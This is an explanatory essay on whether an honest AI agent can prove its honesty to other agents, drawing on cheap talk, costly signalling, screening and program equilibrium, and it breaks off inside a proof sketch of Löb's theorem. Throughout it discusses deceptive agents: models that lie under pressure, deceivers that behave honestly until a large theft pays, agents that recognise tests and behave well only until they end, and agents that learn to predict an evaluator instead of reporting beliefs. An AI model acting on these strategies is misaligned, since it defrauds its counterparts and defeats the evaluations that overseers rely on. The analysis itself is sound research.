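# Can an honest AI agent prove its honesty to other agents?

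## Why an honest agent's word is not proof

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a person or organisation by taking its own actions, such as sending messages, buying things or handing part of the work to another agent. In December 2026, OpenAI made Dots, its assistants that complete tasks on a user's computer, available to more subscribers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Agents also deal with each other. In *Project Deal*, a one-week experiment, Anthropic set up a classified-ads marketplace for employees of its San Francisco office in which AI agents represented both the buyer and the seller.

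When AI agents deal with each other, each has to judge whether the other's statements are true and whether it will keep its promises. Each has reason to doubt the other. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a review of research on language models that set prices and negotiate, describes a recurring finding that the models behave worse when honesty and payoff conflict. An honest agent therefore benefits from showing that it is honest, but a dishonest agent can make the same statements.

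### Honesty and accuracy

An agent is honest if it says what it believes, and accurate if its beliefs match the facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as stating something the speaker doesn't believe, intending the receiver to take it as true, and inaccuracy as holding a false belief. A seller's agent that sincerely gives the wrong delivery date is inaccurate but honest. An agent that knows the goods are broken and describes them as sound is lying, even though its belief is accurate. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction formally, defining an answer as truthful if it matches the world and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable given what it has observed.

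An agent's record of correct statements thus depends on both its knowledge and its honesty. To measure honesty separately, Ren and colleagues pressured language models to state a falsehood, then asked them neutrally about the same fact to establish what each model believed. Across 27 models available in early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest.

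The definition assumes that someone can find out what an agent believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. Researchers also disagree about whether withholding information is deceptive. Ren and colleagues count only explicit falsehoods, whereas Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, also count withholding information that others need.

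Between trading partners, honesty has to cover promises as well as statements. An honest agent says what it believes and does what it says it will do, even when it would gain by deceiving. A deceiver imitates an honest agent until it would gain more by betraying the other side's trust, so the two may behave identically for a long time.

### Cheap talk and the copying argument

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody, and can't be checked. "I am an honest agent" is cheap talk, however long or eloquent the wording. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates the problem with Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability and wants the demanding, better-paid job whatever her ability. If the employer gave that job to anyone who claimed high ability, Sally would make the claim even if her ability were low, so the employer would learn nothing from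 it.

The same argument applies to a market for services. Suppose a buyer's agent can pay $100 for a service that is worth $150 to it if the service is as described and $0 if not. Serving honestly costs the seller $70, and cheating costs nothing. The gains and losses are these:

| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays an honest seller | +$50 | +$30 |
| Buyer pays a deceiver | −$100 | +$100 |
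| Buyer walks away | $0 | $0 |

Let *p* be the share of honest sellers. A buyer who cannot tell sellers apart expects to gain 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*) dollars from a purchase, so it buys only if *p* is at least two thirds. If half the sellers are honest, a purchase loses $25 on average, so no trade happens. The deceivers earn nothing, but each honest seller also forgoes $30, and the buyer forgoes the $50 it would have gained from an honest seller.

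A lower price would make some of these trades possible. If half the sellers are honest, the buyer would pay up to $75, which would give an honest seller a profit of $5 and a deceiver $75. If fewer than about 47% are honest, the service is worth less to the buyer on average than the $70 it costs an honest seller to provide, so the buyer would reject any price that covers that cost.

Suppose sellers can send messages, and an honest seller sends a particular message with probability *h* while a deceiver sends it with probability *d*. By Bayes' rule, a buyer who hears the message should put the chance that the seller is honest at *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*d*). If both kinds of seller send the message equally often, this equals *p*, so the message doesn't change the buyer's estimate. When half of sellers are honest, the message can justify a purchase at $100 only if deceivers send it at most half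 as often as honest sellers do. But if the message did lead to purchases, every deceiver would send it, because sending it would earn $100 and staying silent would earn nothing. Deceivers will therefore copy any message that raises trust until it no longer does. They even have more to gain from a sale than honest sellers do, $100 compared with $30.

Checking the result afterwards does not reliably expose a dishonest agent, because honest agents also fail. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who decides whether to delegate a task after an AI agent reports how confident it is. If the user assumes that reports are honest, a failed task looks like bad luck, so an agent with low confidence can safely report high confidence. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the model's last round, when the agent has no future business to protect.

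Language-model agents do not always reason as the copying argument implies they should, and can trust too much or too little. In the bargaining trials of *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), uninformed agents tended to believe informed agents that were deceiving them. In a game that Casey and colleagues ran, agents often doubted honest warnings, and 44% of those that voiced doubt walked into the danger, compared with 21% of those that did not.

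### Pooling, separating and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If half the sellers are honest, one equilibrium is for every seller to claim honesty and for the buyer to ignore the claim and refuse to buy. No seller can do better by saying something else, and the buyer would lose money on average by buying.

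This is a pooling equilibrium, one in which honest agents and deceivers look the same. In a separating equilibrium they behave differently, so others can tell them apart. Talk alone cannot separate them in the $100 market, because a deceiver would gain by saying whatever the honest sellers say. An honest seller needs a better signal, meaning an observable act or piece of evidence that lets others infer what kind of agent they face. Some signals work because sending them is a greater burden for a deceiver than for an honest agent.

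Pooling does not always prevent trade. If 70% of sellers are honest, the buyer buys from everyone and gains $5 on average. Honest sellers then get their $30, and the buyer bears the losses from deceptive ones.

In the $100 market only the seller can cheat, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players are tempted to. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is better against both a cooperator (5 instead of 3) and a defector (1 instead of 0), so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, although both players prefer mutual cooperation.

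Promises do not help here because they fail two tests described by Farrell and Rabin. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "I will cooperate" is not self-signaling, because a player who plans to defect also wants the other to expect cooperation. It is not self-committing either, because if the other player believes the promise and cooperates, the speaker gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it.

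A promise can also be self-committing without being self-signaling. In a game called the stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, he gets 0 and the other gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best to hunt stag too. It is not self-signaling, because even a hunter who plans to catch rabbits wants the other to hunt stag, since he then gets 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the other hunter should give the promise no weight. Farrell and Rabin see merit in this argument but suspect that talking would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal.

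### When talk alone informs

Talk can carry information if the speaker's and listener's interests overlap enough. In a second version of Farrell and Rabin's job example, Sally would find the demanding job too stressful if her ability were low, so she has no reason to claim ability she lacks, and the employer can believe her. Two agents that work for the same owner, or that only need to agree on a file format, are in much the same position.

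*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic treatment of the cases in between. A sender knows a number that matters to both parties, and a receiver acts on what the sender reports. The sender would like the receiver to act as if the number were somewhat higher than it is. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the number lies in, and the report is more informative when the two parties' preferences are more similar.

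In a standard version of the model that Wolitzky (2024) sets out for MIT students in *Lecture 4*, each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred action. Suppose the right amount of a service for a client is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and an adviser agent that knows the amount does best if the client buys 0.1 more. If the client took exact figures at face value, the adviser would add 0.1 to each of them. But two rough messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", are credible. The client responds by buying 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two intervals. If the right amount is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants the client to buy 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the messages. It prefers the low message for any lower amount and the high message for any higher one. In general the dividing point is 0.5 minus twice the adviser's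 bias (0.1 here), so with a bias of 0.25 or more, even two messages cannot be credible.

The $100 market is beyond that limit because a deceiver wants the buyer to pay in every case. Wolitzky lists situations in which every equilibrium is uninformative, and one of them is when the sender always wants the same one of two actions. A sender can still convey some information if there is more than one thing to talk about. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller with two goods does not care which one the buyer takes, and so can credibly say which is better. That raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. The seller still cannot credibly say that either good is worth buying.

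All of these results assume that speakers lie whenever lying benefits them. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts, and they read some bargaining experiments as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. Such people are honest agents in the full sense, and their existence raises *p* and therefore the general level of trust, but a listener still can't tell from their words which speakers they are.

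### Four things an agent might prove

"Proving honesty" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

An agent might prove a stated fact, for example that the service passed a certain test on Tuesday. Wolitzky contrasts cheap talk with verifiable or "hard" information, where the messages a sender can send depend on the facts. A signed test result that only a passing service can obtain is hard information. But it proves only what it states, and a deceiver can present true, favourable facts and omit the rest.

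An agent might prove which software is running. The buyer's agent could then know that it is dealing with a particular program, perhaps one that others have tested, but it would still need to know how that program behaves.

An agent selling a service might prove that it will deliver, or that it will lose a deposit if it does not. This may be all the buyer needs for a single purchase, but it does not show that the seller is honest, because a dishonest seller will also deliver if it stands to lose enough.

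Finally, an agent might try to prove its disposition, meaning how it would act across situations, including untested ones. This is what people usually mean by proving honesty, since an honest agent is by definition honest even when deceiving would benefit it. It is also the hardest of the four to prove, because any finite record of good conduct fits an honest agent and a deceiver that has not yet met a large enough temptation equally well.

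Friedl and colleagues proved that a training method that uses only behaviour, and has no preference among equally capable agents, cannot guarantee an honest agent if the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training cases. In their example, an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels, which happen to be right every time. The agent may learn to report what it believes about the code, or it may learn to predict what the engineer would say. The two policies give the same answers throughout training and differ only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem concerns developers, but a trading partner is usually in a worse position because it sees less of the agent's behaviour and plays no part in its training. The result rules out certainty from behaviour alone, but it leaves open strong but incomplete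 evidence, as well as evidence from inside the agent, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a direction for future work.

### How AI agents differ from people

People face the same problem and have never fully solved it, but AI agents have some properties that people lack. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that anyone who has an agent's software can easily copy it. Testing one copy therefore provides evidence about other copies that run with the same instructions. Others can, at least in principle, inspect an agent's code or internal states. Hammond and colleagues list mutual simulation and transparency among the research directions for problems of trust and commitment. An examiner can also reset an agent to the same starting point and offer it a thousand slightly different temptations, without it remembering the earlier ones.

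Some of these properties also help deceivers. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. Its owner can show examiners one program and deploy another. Software can also change identities easily. A person who cheats has one face and usually one legal name, but the operator of a deceptive agent can take the buyer's $100, delete the account and return under another name with no history. Honest newcomers have no history either, so buyers can't tell them from a deceiver with a new account.

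## Theory of signals: when a cost keeps deceivers out

Copying a message costs a deceiver nothing, so economists have looked for acts that would cost it something. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) set out the standard model, in which the hidden trait is a worker's productivity and the costly act is getting an education.

### Spence's job market

An employer cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them, but can see how much education they have. Members of Group I produce 1 unit of value, and members of Group II produce 2. Education adds nothing to what anyone produces. An amount *y* of education costs *y* in money and effort for a member of Group I, but only *y*/2 for a member of Group II.

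Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least *y\** units of education belongs to Group II, and pays those applicants 2 and everyone else 1. Applicants then have no reason to get any amount of education other than zero or *y\**. Members of Group I get none if 1 > 2 − *y\**, or *y\** > 1. Members of Group II get *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, or *y\** < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and the employer's experience with the people it hires confirms its belief.

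If the requirement is 1.5, a member of Group I ends up with 0.5 by getting educated and 1 otherwise, while a member of Group II ends up with 1.25 by getting educated and 1 otherwise. A requirement of 0.8 would fail because both groups would meet it, and a requirement of 2.5 would fail because neither would.

Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for more productive applicants. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would face the same choice and make the same decision. The assumption has to hold for the trait the employer cares about. Spence notes that a signal's cost may correlate with one kind of ability and not another, so the same qualification can be informative for some jobs and useless for others. For example, a hard programming exam is easier for an agent that programs well, but being honest doesn't make it easier.

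Separation can also leave both groups worse off. Without signalling, the employer would pay everyone the average productivity, which is 1.5 if the groups are equally large. With an education requirement of 1.5, members of Group I get 1 and members of Group II get 1.25 after subtracting the cost of their education.

Spence calls attributes that a person can change "signals" and those that a person cannot change, such as age, "indices". An AI agent has few indices, because its operator can change its name, writing style and underlying software. Evidence about an agent therefore has to come mostly from signals, and their value depends on what they would cost a deceiver.

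### Why a flat fee fails

In the $100 market, an honest seller earns $30 from a sale and a deceiver earns $100. Suppose buyers trust only sellers that have paid a fee, for example to join a register. The fee is the same for everyone.

| Fee | Honest seller's gain | Deceiver's gain | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | $80 | Both |
| $50 | −$20 | $50 | Deceivers only |
| $120 | −$90 | −$20 | Neither |

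Deceivers would pay any fee that honest sellers would pay, and only deceivers would pay a fee between $30 and $100. If buyers took a $50 fee as a sign of honesty, they would meet only deceivers. A $20 fee would leave the mix of sellers unchanged. If half of them were deceivers, buyers would still refuse to buy, and no seller would recover the fee.

To separate the two kinds of seller, the signal has to cost an honest seller less than $30 and a deceiver more than $100. A deceiver saves $70 by not doing the work, so at a price *P* it gains *P* from a sale, while an honest seller gains *P* − 70. The signal must therefore cost the deceiver at least $70 more, whatever the price.

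This condition is harder to meet than Spence's. Both of his groups gain the same amount from being taken for Group II, so any difference in cost is enough for some requirement to separate them. But a deceptive seller gains more from trust than an honest one does, so the difference in cost has to exceed the difference in gain.

### Handicaps and the cost of cheating

Biologists encountered the same problem in animals. A peahen benefits from choosing a healthy mate, so every peacock benefits from looking healthy, whether or not he is. In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's huge tail is believable because it is a handicap that only a strong male can survive. He later extended this idea to all signals as the "handicap principle", which holds that waste makes a signal reliable. In this literature, a signal is honest if the receiver can correctly infer the sender's quality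 from it, whatever the sender's character.

Grafen (1990) modelled the idea mathematically in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*. Each male has a true quality that females cannot see, and he chooses how much to advertise. Females infer his quality from the advertising. A male's fitness falls as he advertises more and rises as females perceive his quality to be higher. Grafen also assumed that better males lose less fitness from advertising, relative to what they gain from it. He proved that under these conditions there is a stable outcome in which better males advertise more and females judge every male correctly.

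In Grafen's worked example, a male's fitness is *p^r q^a*, where *p* is his perceived quality, *q* is his true quality, *a* is his level of advertising, and *r* is a constant that reflects how much mating success depends on perceived quality. His chance of survival is *q^a*. If a male with a quality of 0.8 doubles his advertising from 1 to 2, his chance of survival falls by a fifth, from 80% to 64%, while that of a male with a quality of 0.4 falls by three fifths, from 40% to 16%. Grafen also proved a converse and concluded that Zahavi had been right. The converse is that if signalling is stable, better males advertise more, and all males benefit from seeming better, then the signals are honest, costly, and costlier for worse males.

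In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026) argue that Grafen misread his own model. A weak male is deterred from growing a longer tail because it would cost him more than it would gain him, regardless of what strong males' tails cost them. The costs that honest signallers actually incur are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Deceptive signals can also be costly, as when a bird fakes a broken wing and draws a predator towards itself. Honesty depends instead on a trade-off, in which a signaller can gain one thing only by losing another, that is worse for those who would cheat.

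Számadó and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people played a signalling game. Players signalled honestly in every version where the trade-off depended on the player's condition, whether honest signals were costly, free or profitable. *Maynard Smith revisited*, a study of learning agents that signal to each other, cites an experiment with blue jays in which honesty persisted when signals were costly and disappeared when they cost little. This seems to conflict with the first result, but making a signal more costly usually makes faking it more costly too, so the blue jay result is compatible with both the view that cost keeps signals honest and the view that the trade-off does.

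In *Honest Signalling Made Simple* (2023), Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues had already replied to earlier versions of this criticism. They accept that the handicap principle is false as a claim about all honest signals, and that the potential cost of deception deters cheats. Their example is a paper wasp whose broken facial spots indicate fighting ability. The spots probably take few resources to produce, but other wasps attack weak individuals that display them.

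Chisausky and colleagues nevertheless defend the narrower "handicap hypothesis", that some signals are honest because they are more costly for worse signallers, and that honest signallers bear substantial costs too. Honest signalling can be costless if the cost of a signal jumps at the point where it becomes dishonest, but every signaller bears a cost if it rises smoothly, as in Grafen's example. Chisausky and colleagues also dispute the idea that signallers with something true to advertise must get more benefit relative to their costs. A starving chick may find begging more exhausting than a well-fed one does and still beg honestly, as long as the best amount of begging differs between the two.

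The two camps disagree about how much of Zahavi's idea remains valid and which mechanisms are common in nature, but they agree that the price an honest agent paid for a signal is a poor measure of how far a buyer should trust it. In the $100 market, a signal that cost honest sellers nothing and deceivers $101 would separate them perfectly, while one that cost both $29 would not separate them at all.

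### The deceiver that waits

A signal that costs everyone the same can still keep deceivers out if honest signallers gain more from being believed. Chisausky and colleagues describe this in begging chicks. If begging attracts predators that endanger every chick equally, only a hungry chick gains enough from the food to justify the risk.

Repeat business could give honest sellers a similar advantage. Suppose each seller can make up to ten sales at $100, and buyers stop dealing with a seller as soon as it cheats one of them. An honest seller earns $300 over ten sales, and a deceiver that cheats on its first sale earns $100. A flat fee of $200 now keeps that deceiver out and leaves the honest seller a profit of $100.

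But a deceiver can serve nine buyers honestly, earning $270, and then cheat the tenth for $100. After the fee, it keeps $170 of the $370 total, more than the honest seller gains. It can therefore afford any fee that an honest seller can, and its record is identical to an honest seller's until the last sale.

The problem grows when the last job is larger. Suppose that nine ordinary sales qualify a seller for a contract on which an honest agent would earn $500 and a deceiver could steal $5,000. An honest seller can expect $770 in all, and a patient deceiver $5,270. The $200 fee, which was enough to deter a $100 theft, is less than 4% of what the patient deceiver stands to make. A fee high enough to deter the patient deceiver would drive out every honest seller.

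Waiting has some drawbacks for the deceiver. It has to do real work that benefits its buyers in the meantime, and the large contract may never come. Waiting is less attractive to a deceiver in a hurry, or to one whose operator expects to be shut down soon. But software costs little to run, and one operator can run many patient agents at the same time.

### Which costs could differ for an AI agent

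In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) applied signalling theory to the companies that develop AI. She asks, among other things, how difficult a signal is to send without doing what it is supposed to indicate. She also warns that companies might not be able to send expensive signals and still compete successfully. Both points also apply to AI agents that want to show each other they are honest.

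**Computation spent.** An agent could solve a difficult but useless puzzle to show that it is serious. The electricity and hardware cost the same whatever the agent intends to do next, so a patient deceiver can pay for them too. Requiring a puzzle for each identity can limit how many false identities an operator creates, but only if each identity earns less than its puzzle costs.

Computation spent on the job itself is different, because proving it leaves the seller less to gain by cheating on that sale. If honest service costs $70, including $40 for computation, and the seller can prove that it carried out that computation for the buyer, a cheat can save only the remaining $30. The proof is not evidence of how the seller will behave on the next sale.

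An agent can signal honesty by giving up an ability that a deceiver would need. For example, an agent that manages purchases could give up its power to make payments without the client's approval. An honest agent would lose some speed, while an agent that planned to empty the account would lose everything it hoped to steal. The deceiver's loss is therefore much larger, and it grows with the size of the planned theft. Waiting does not help a deceiver as long as the power is really gone.

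This signal works only if others can see that the ability is gone and will stay gone. An operator might restore an older copy of the agent, or keep a second agent that still has the ability. The deceiver may also have another way to cheat, such as taking secret commissions from suppliers. Even when the restriction holds, it shows only that the agent cannot commit one kind of betrayal, and a deceiver with no other plan to cheat might accept it to get ordinary business. Giving up a useful ability also hurts honest agents, which may lose customers to rivals that kept it.

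**Openness to inspection.** An honest agent that lets others examine its code or past conduct gives up some privacy and perhaps some trade secrets. A deceiver also risks exposure. Suppose a deceiver gains $100 from a sale, and an inspection costs every seller $10. The inspection never wrongly flags an honest seller, but it catches a deceiver with probability *d*, and a deceiver who is caught makes no sale. The deceiver expects to gain 100(1 − *d*) − 10 dollars, so it stays away only if *d* is above 90%. If a sale would eventually let it steal $5,000, *d* would have to be above 99.8%.

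Whether inspection can be that good depends on what is being inspected. A few lines of code that make an agent cheat on its tenth sale are easy to spot, but a language model's behavior comes from billions of numerical parameters that nobody can yet read reliably. If the inspection covers only what an agent has done so far, a deceiver can appear open by waiting to cheat.

**Refusing profitable lies in public.** Suppose a buyer is about to overpay by $60 because of a misunderstanding, and the seller corrects the mistake while other agents are watching. The seller gives up $60 whether it is honest or not. A deceiver will make the same correction if the trust it gains is worth more than $60, so onlookers learn only that the seller values its reputation at more than $60. Twenty such refusals would cost a deceiver $1,200, but it would still profit if they led to the $5,000 theft.

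A deceiver may not even have to give up the money, because its operator could use a second account to play the confused buyer. A refusal would be more informative if the seller had not arranged the temptation and did not know that anyone was watching, which requires the other side to design the test.

### Screening and the market for lemons

In signalling, the informed party acts first to show what it is. In screening, the uninformed party acts first by setting a test or offering a choice, and learns from how the informed party responds. For example, a buyer screens sellers by giving each one a trial task.

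In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) applies screening to AI agents that advertise their skills. The title ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car) refers to a 1970 analysis in which the economist George Akerlof showed that hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Buyers who cannot judge quality will pay only for average quality. That price is too low for the best sellers, so they leave, the average falls, and buyers offer still less.

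Suppose five agents sell services worth $50, $100, $150, $200 and $250 to buyers, and each agent will accept no less than 80% of its service's value. Buyers who cannot tell the agents apart offer the average value, $150. The best two agents want at least $160 and $200, so they leave. The remaining three services are worth $100 on average, so buyers lower their offer to $100, and the agent that wants $120 leaves. The offer then falls to $75, and the agent that wants $80 leaves. Only the $50 service is still for sale, although buyers would have gained from all five if they could have told them apart.

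Mittal argues that networks of AI agents have the same structure. Under the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, two widely used standards for connecting agents and tools, an agent lists the skills it offers but not how often it succeeds. A reliable agent and an unreliable one can publish the same description, so an agent earns nothing extra by spending money to become reliable.

Mittal proposes adding a "Trust Layer" on top of the existing protocols. Instead of just naming a skill, an agent would publish a detailed claim, for example that it summarises a certain kind of contract clause correctly 91% of the time, on a named test, using a particular software version, with the claim expiring after 30 days. Buyers could check the claim by setting the agent a task whose answer they already know, or rely on an independent evaluator that runs a public test and signs a transcript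 others can reproduce. Records of past work would follow the agent, but a change to its underlying model would cancel the old evidence.

The mathematics resembles Spence's. Let *g* be what an unreliable agent would gain if buyers took it for a reliable one. Earning a credential costs a reliable agent *c_H* and an unreliable agent *c_H* + *c*, where *c* is the extra cost of faking competence. A reliable agent gets the credential if *c_H* is at most *g*, and an unreliable agent does not if *c_H* + *c* is more than *g*. Mittal proves that buyers can tell the two apart when both conditions hold, and that they never can without verification. If the credential costs a reliable agent nothing, *c* must exceed *g*.

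Mittal illustrated the result with a simulation in which agents repeatedly decided whether to invest in reliability and what to advertise. Half of the agents invested at the start. Those that invested succeeded 92% of the time, and the others 55%. When buyers had to trust advertisements, investment fell almost to zero within a few rounds, and buyers got 55% reliability. When screening made *c* 1.5 times *g*, about 58% of agents invested, and buyers got close to 92% reliability because they could find the reliable agents. Mittal also varied the cost of faking and found that overclaiming collapsed just as *c* passed *g*.

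Errors also accumulate when agents pass work along a chain. Five agents in a row that each succeed 55% of the time produce a correct result only about 5% of the time. When the agents were screened and a check at every step caught half of the remaining errors, the chain's success rate stayed above 80%.

The simulation used no language models, and Mittal assumed the reliabilities and costs. It shows the theorem's effects over time but does not estimate how large *c* or *g* would be in a real market. Mittal also notes that the scheme breaks down when a task has no answer that a buyer can check, when an evaluator colludes with the agent it evaluates, or when an agent can discard its identity and so has little to lose from a bad record.

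A more basic limit is that this kind of screening tests competence. Mittal's typical bad seller is sincerely wrong about its own abilities, and a challenge exposes it because it cannot do the task. A deceiver that can do the task but plans to cheat later passes as easily as an honest agent. For such a deceiver *c* is zero, and the two conditions contradict each other, since *c_H* would have to be both no more than *g* and greater than *g*. Like a flat fee, a competence test then cannot admit honest agents while keeping these deceivers out.

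Screening for honesty requires a test on which a deceiver would want to behave differently from an honest agent. A buyer could hide jobs with known answers among real ones and make it look as if a lie would go unnoticed. A deceiver that cannot tell which jobs are tests risks exposure whenever it lies.

How well that works depends on how much an agent loses if it is caught. Mittal estimates that an agent that regularly overclaims loses future business worth about *pg*δ/(1 − δ), where *p* is the chance of detection in each period, *g* is the value of that business per period, and δ is the present value of a dollar earned one period later. If *p* is 20%, *g* is $100 and δ is 0.9, the loss is about $180, which is enough to deter an agent that would gain $100 by cheating.

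The prospect of losing future business is not enough to deter an agent that is honest on every small job and cheats once for $1,000. Even if the agent were certain to be caught, it would lose only $900, so the theft would still pay. The buyer would have to keep the stakes of each job below the value of the seller's future business, or make sure that a cheat also loses something else, such as a deposit.

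## Theory of program equilibrium: agents that read each other's source code

A deposit or a trial task can discourage cheating, but the buyer cannot see what the seller plans to do. When software makes the decision, the plan is in its source code, which the seller can show the buyer before either side acts. A deceiver can copy an honest agent's words and then cheat, but if it copies an honest agent's program and lets that program decide, it will act as the honest agent would have.

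Game theorists study this possibility in open-source games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before acting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each program outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the players get the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 or 0). A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 had already described the central example, as Oesterheld notes in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

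### Cooperating with an exact copy

The example is a program that cooperates only with itself:

```
CliqueBot, given the other player's program:
    if the other program is identical to this one:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) named the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique. CliqueBot can compare the other program's text with its own by using quining, a technique that lets a program reproduce its own text.

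Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Each program reads the other, finds a match and cooperates, so each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot finds no match and defects. The player who switched then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 3, so neither player gains by switching, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gets 5, because the other player's choice stays the same. Here, switching changes the text that the other program reads and therefore what that program does. This makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against a program that always defects.

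CliqueBot is also brittle, because it compares text instead of behaviour. In *49*, a podcast interview by Filan (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that two CliqueBots would defect against each other if one contained an extra space, or stated the same rule in a different order ("if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate"). Two companies that wrote their agents separately would have to agree on every character beforehand. A program could instead carry a list of acceptable partners, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody would then have to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

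Looser checks of the text can instead be fooled by words that have no effect on what the program does. Filan took part in a tournament where many programs searched their opponent's code for a line that meant "I will cooperate with you" and cooperated if they found it. As Oesterheld remembered it, the winning program in an earlier tournament contained the expected words and defected anyway.

### The folk theorem for program games

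Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs program equilibria can produce, a kind of result game theorists call a folk theorem. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer restate it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), a program equilibrium can achieve a set of payoffs if and only if the payoffs are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players could get them on average by each choosing a strategy, possibly a random one, independently of the others. They are individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst the other player can do is defect, and a player can then still secure 1.

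The programs that achieve these payoffs extend CliqueBot. Each checks whether the other player has submitted the agreed program. If so, it plays its part of the agreed strategy, and if not, it punishes the other player.

The agreement need not be fair. Suppose that player A's program cooperates 60% of the time and player B's always cooperates. A gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 on average, and B gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. B would like better terms, but any other program would make A's defect and leave B with at most 1. A could cooperate as little as a third of the time, which would give B exactly 1. If A cooperated any less often, B would do better to defect.

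The theorem therefore covers fair bargains, lopsided ones and mutual defection, and the players still have to agree on one. Tennenholtz's proof relies on comparing the programs' text, so all these equilibria are as brittle as CliqueBot.

### Programs that prove things about each other

Barasz and colleagues had programs search for a proof instead of comparing texts. In a formal proof, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a computer can check it. Logicians can translate statements about programs into statements about whole numbers, so the axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove facts such as "this program cooperates when it reads that one". A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

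FairBot is an idealisation, because no finite search can rule out that a longer proof exists. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version that gives up after trying every text of up to *k* characters. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and others call it DupocBot:

```
DupocBot(k), given the other player's program:
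    for every text of at most k characters:
        if the text proves that the other program
        will cooperate with DupocBot(k):
            cooperate and stop
    defect
```

No opponent can exploit DupocBot if its proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent will cooperate, so it never ends up with 0 while the opponent gets 5. It defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists, and cooperates with a program that always cooperates if *k* is large enough, because the proof is then easy to find. Critch and colleagues illustrate the role of *k* with a similar program that looks for proofs of defection. Ten characters are too few for a proof that even an always-defecting program will defect, but a billion are ample.

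When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, both programs cooperate once *k* is large enough. This result is harder to see, because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Such a proof would seem to need another proof inside it, and so on without end, which could never fit into *k* characters. If that were so, both searches would fail and both programs would defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members over several talks what would happen, and about 95% predicted defection.

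The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that, for any statement *P*, if a proof system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P* itself.

By Löb's theorem, a sound proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can also prove outright. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could prove everything, including falsehoods.

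For DupocBot, let *P* be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If *P* has a proof of at most *k* characters, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true. Anyone can verify this conditional by reading DupocBot's code, and it is also provable in the proof system. Löb's theorem applies when the system can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, so *P* has a proof.

Critch and colleagues outline why this works. Logic allows sentences that refer to their own provability. Let *S* be the sentence "If *S* has a proof, then DupocBot and its copy cooperate." The argument, leaving aside the lengths of the proofs, runs as follows:

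1. Suppose *S* has a proof. The proof system can check proofs, so it can also prove that *S* has one. Combining this with *S* gives a proof that the two programs cooperate.
2. If there is a proof that the two programs cooperate, they find it and cooperate.
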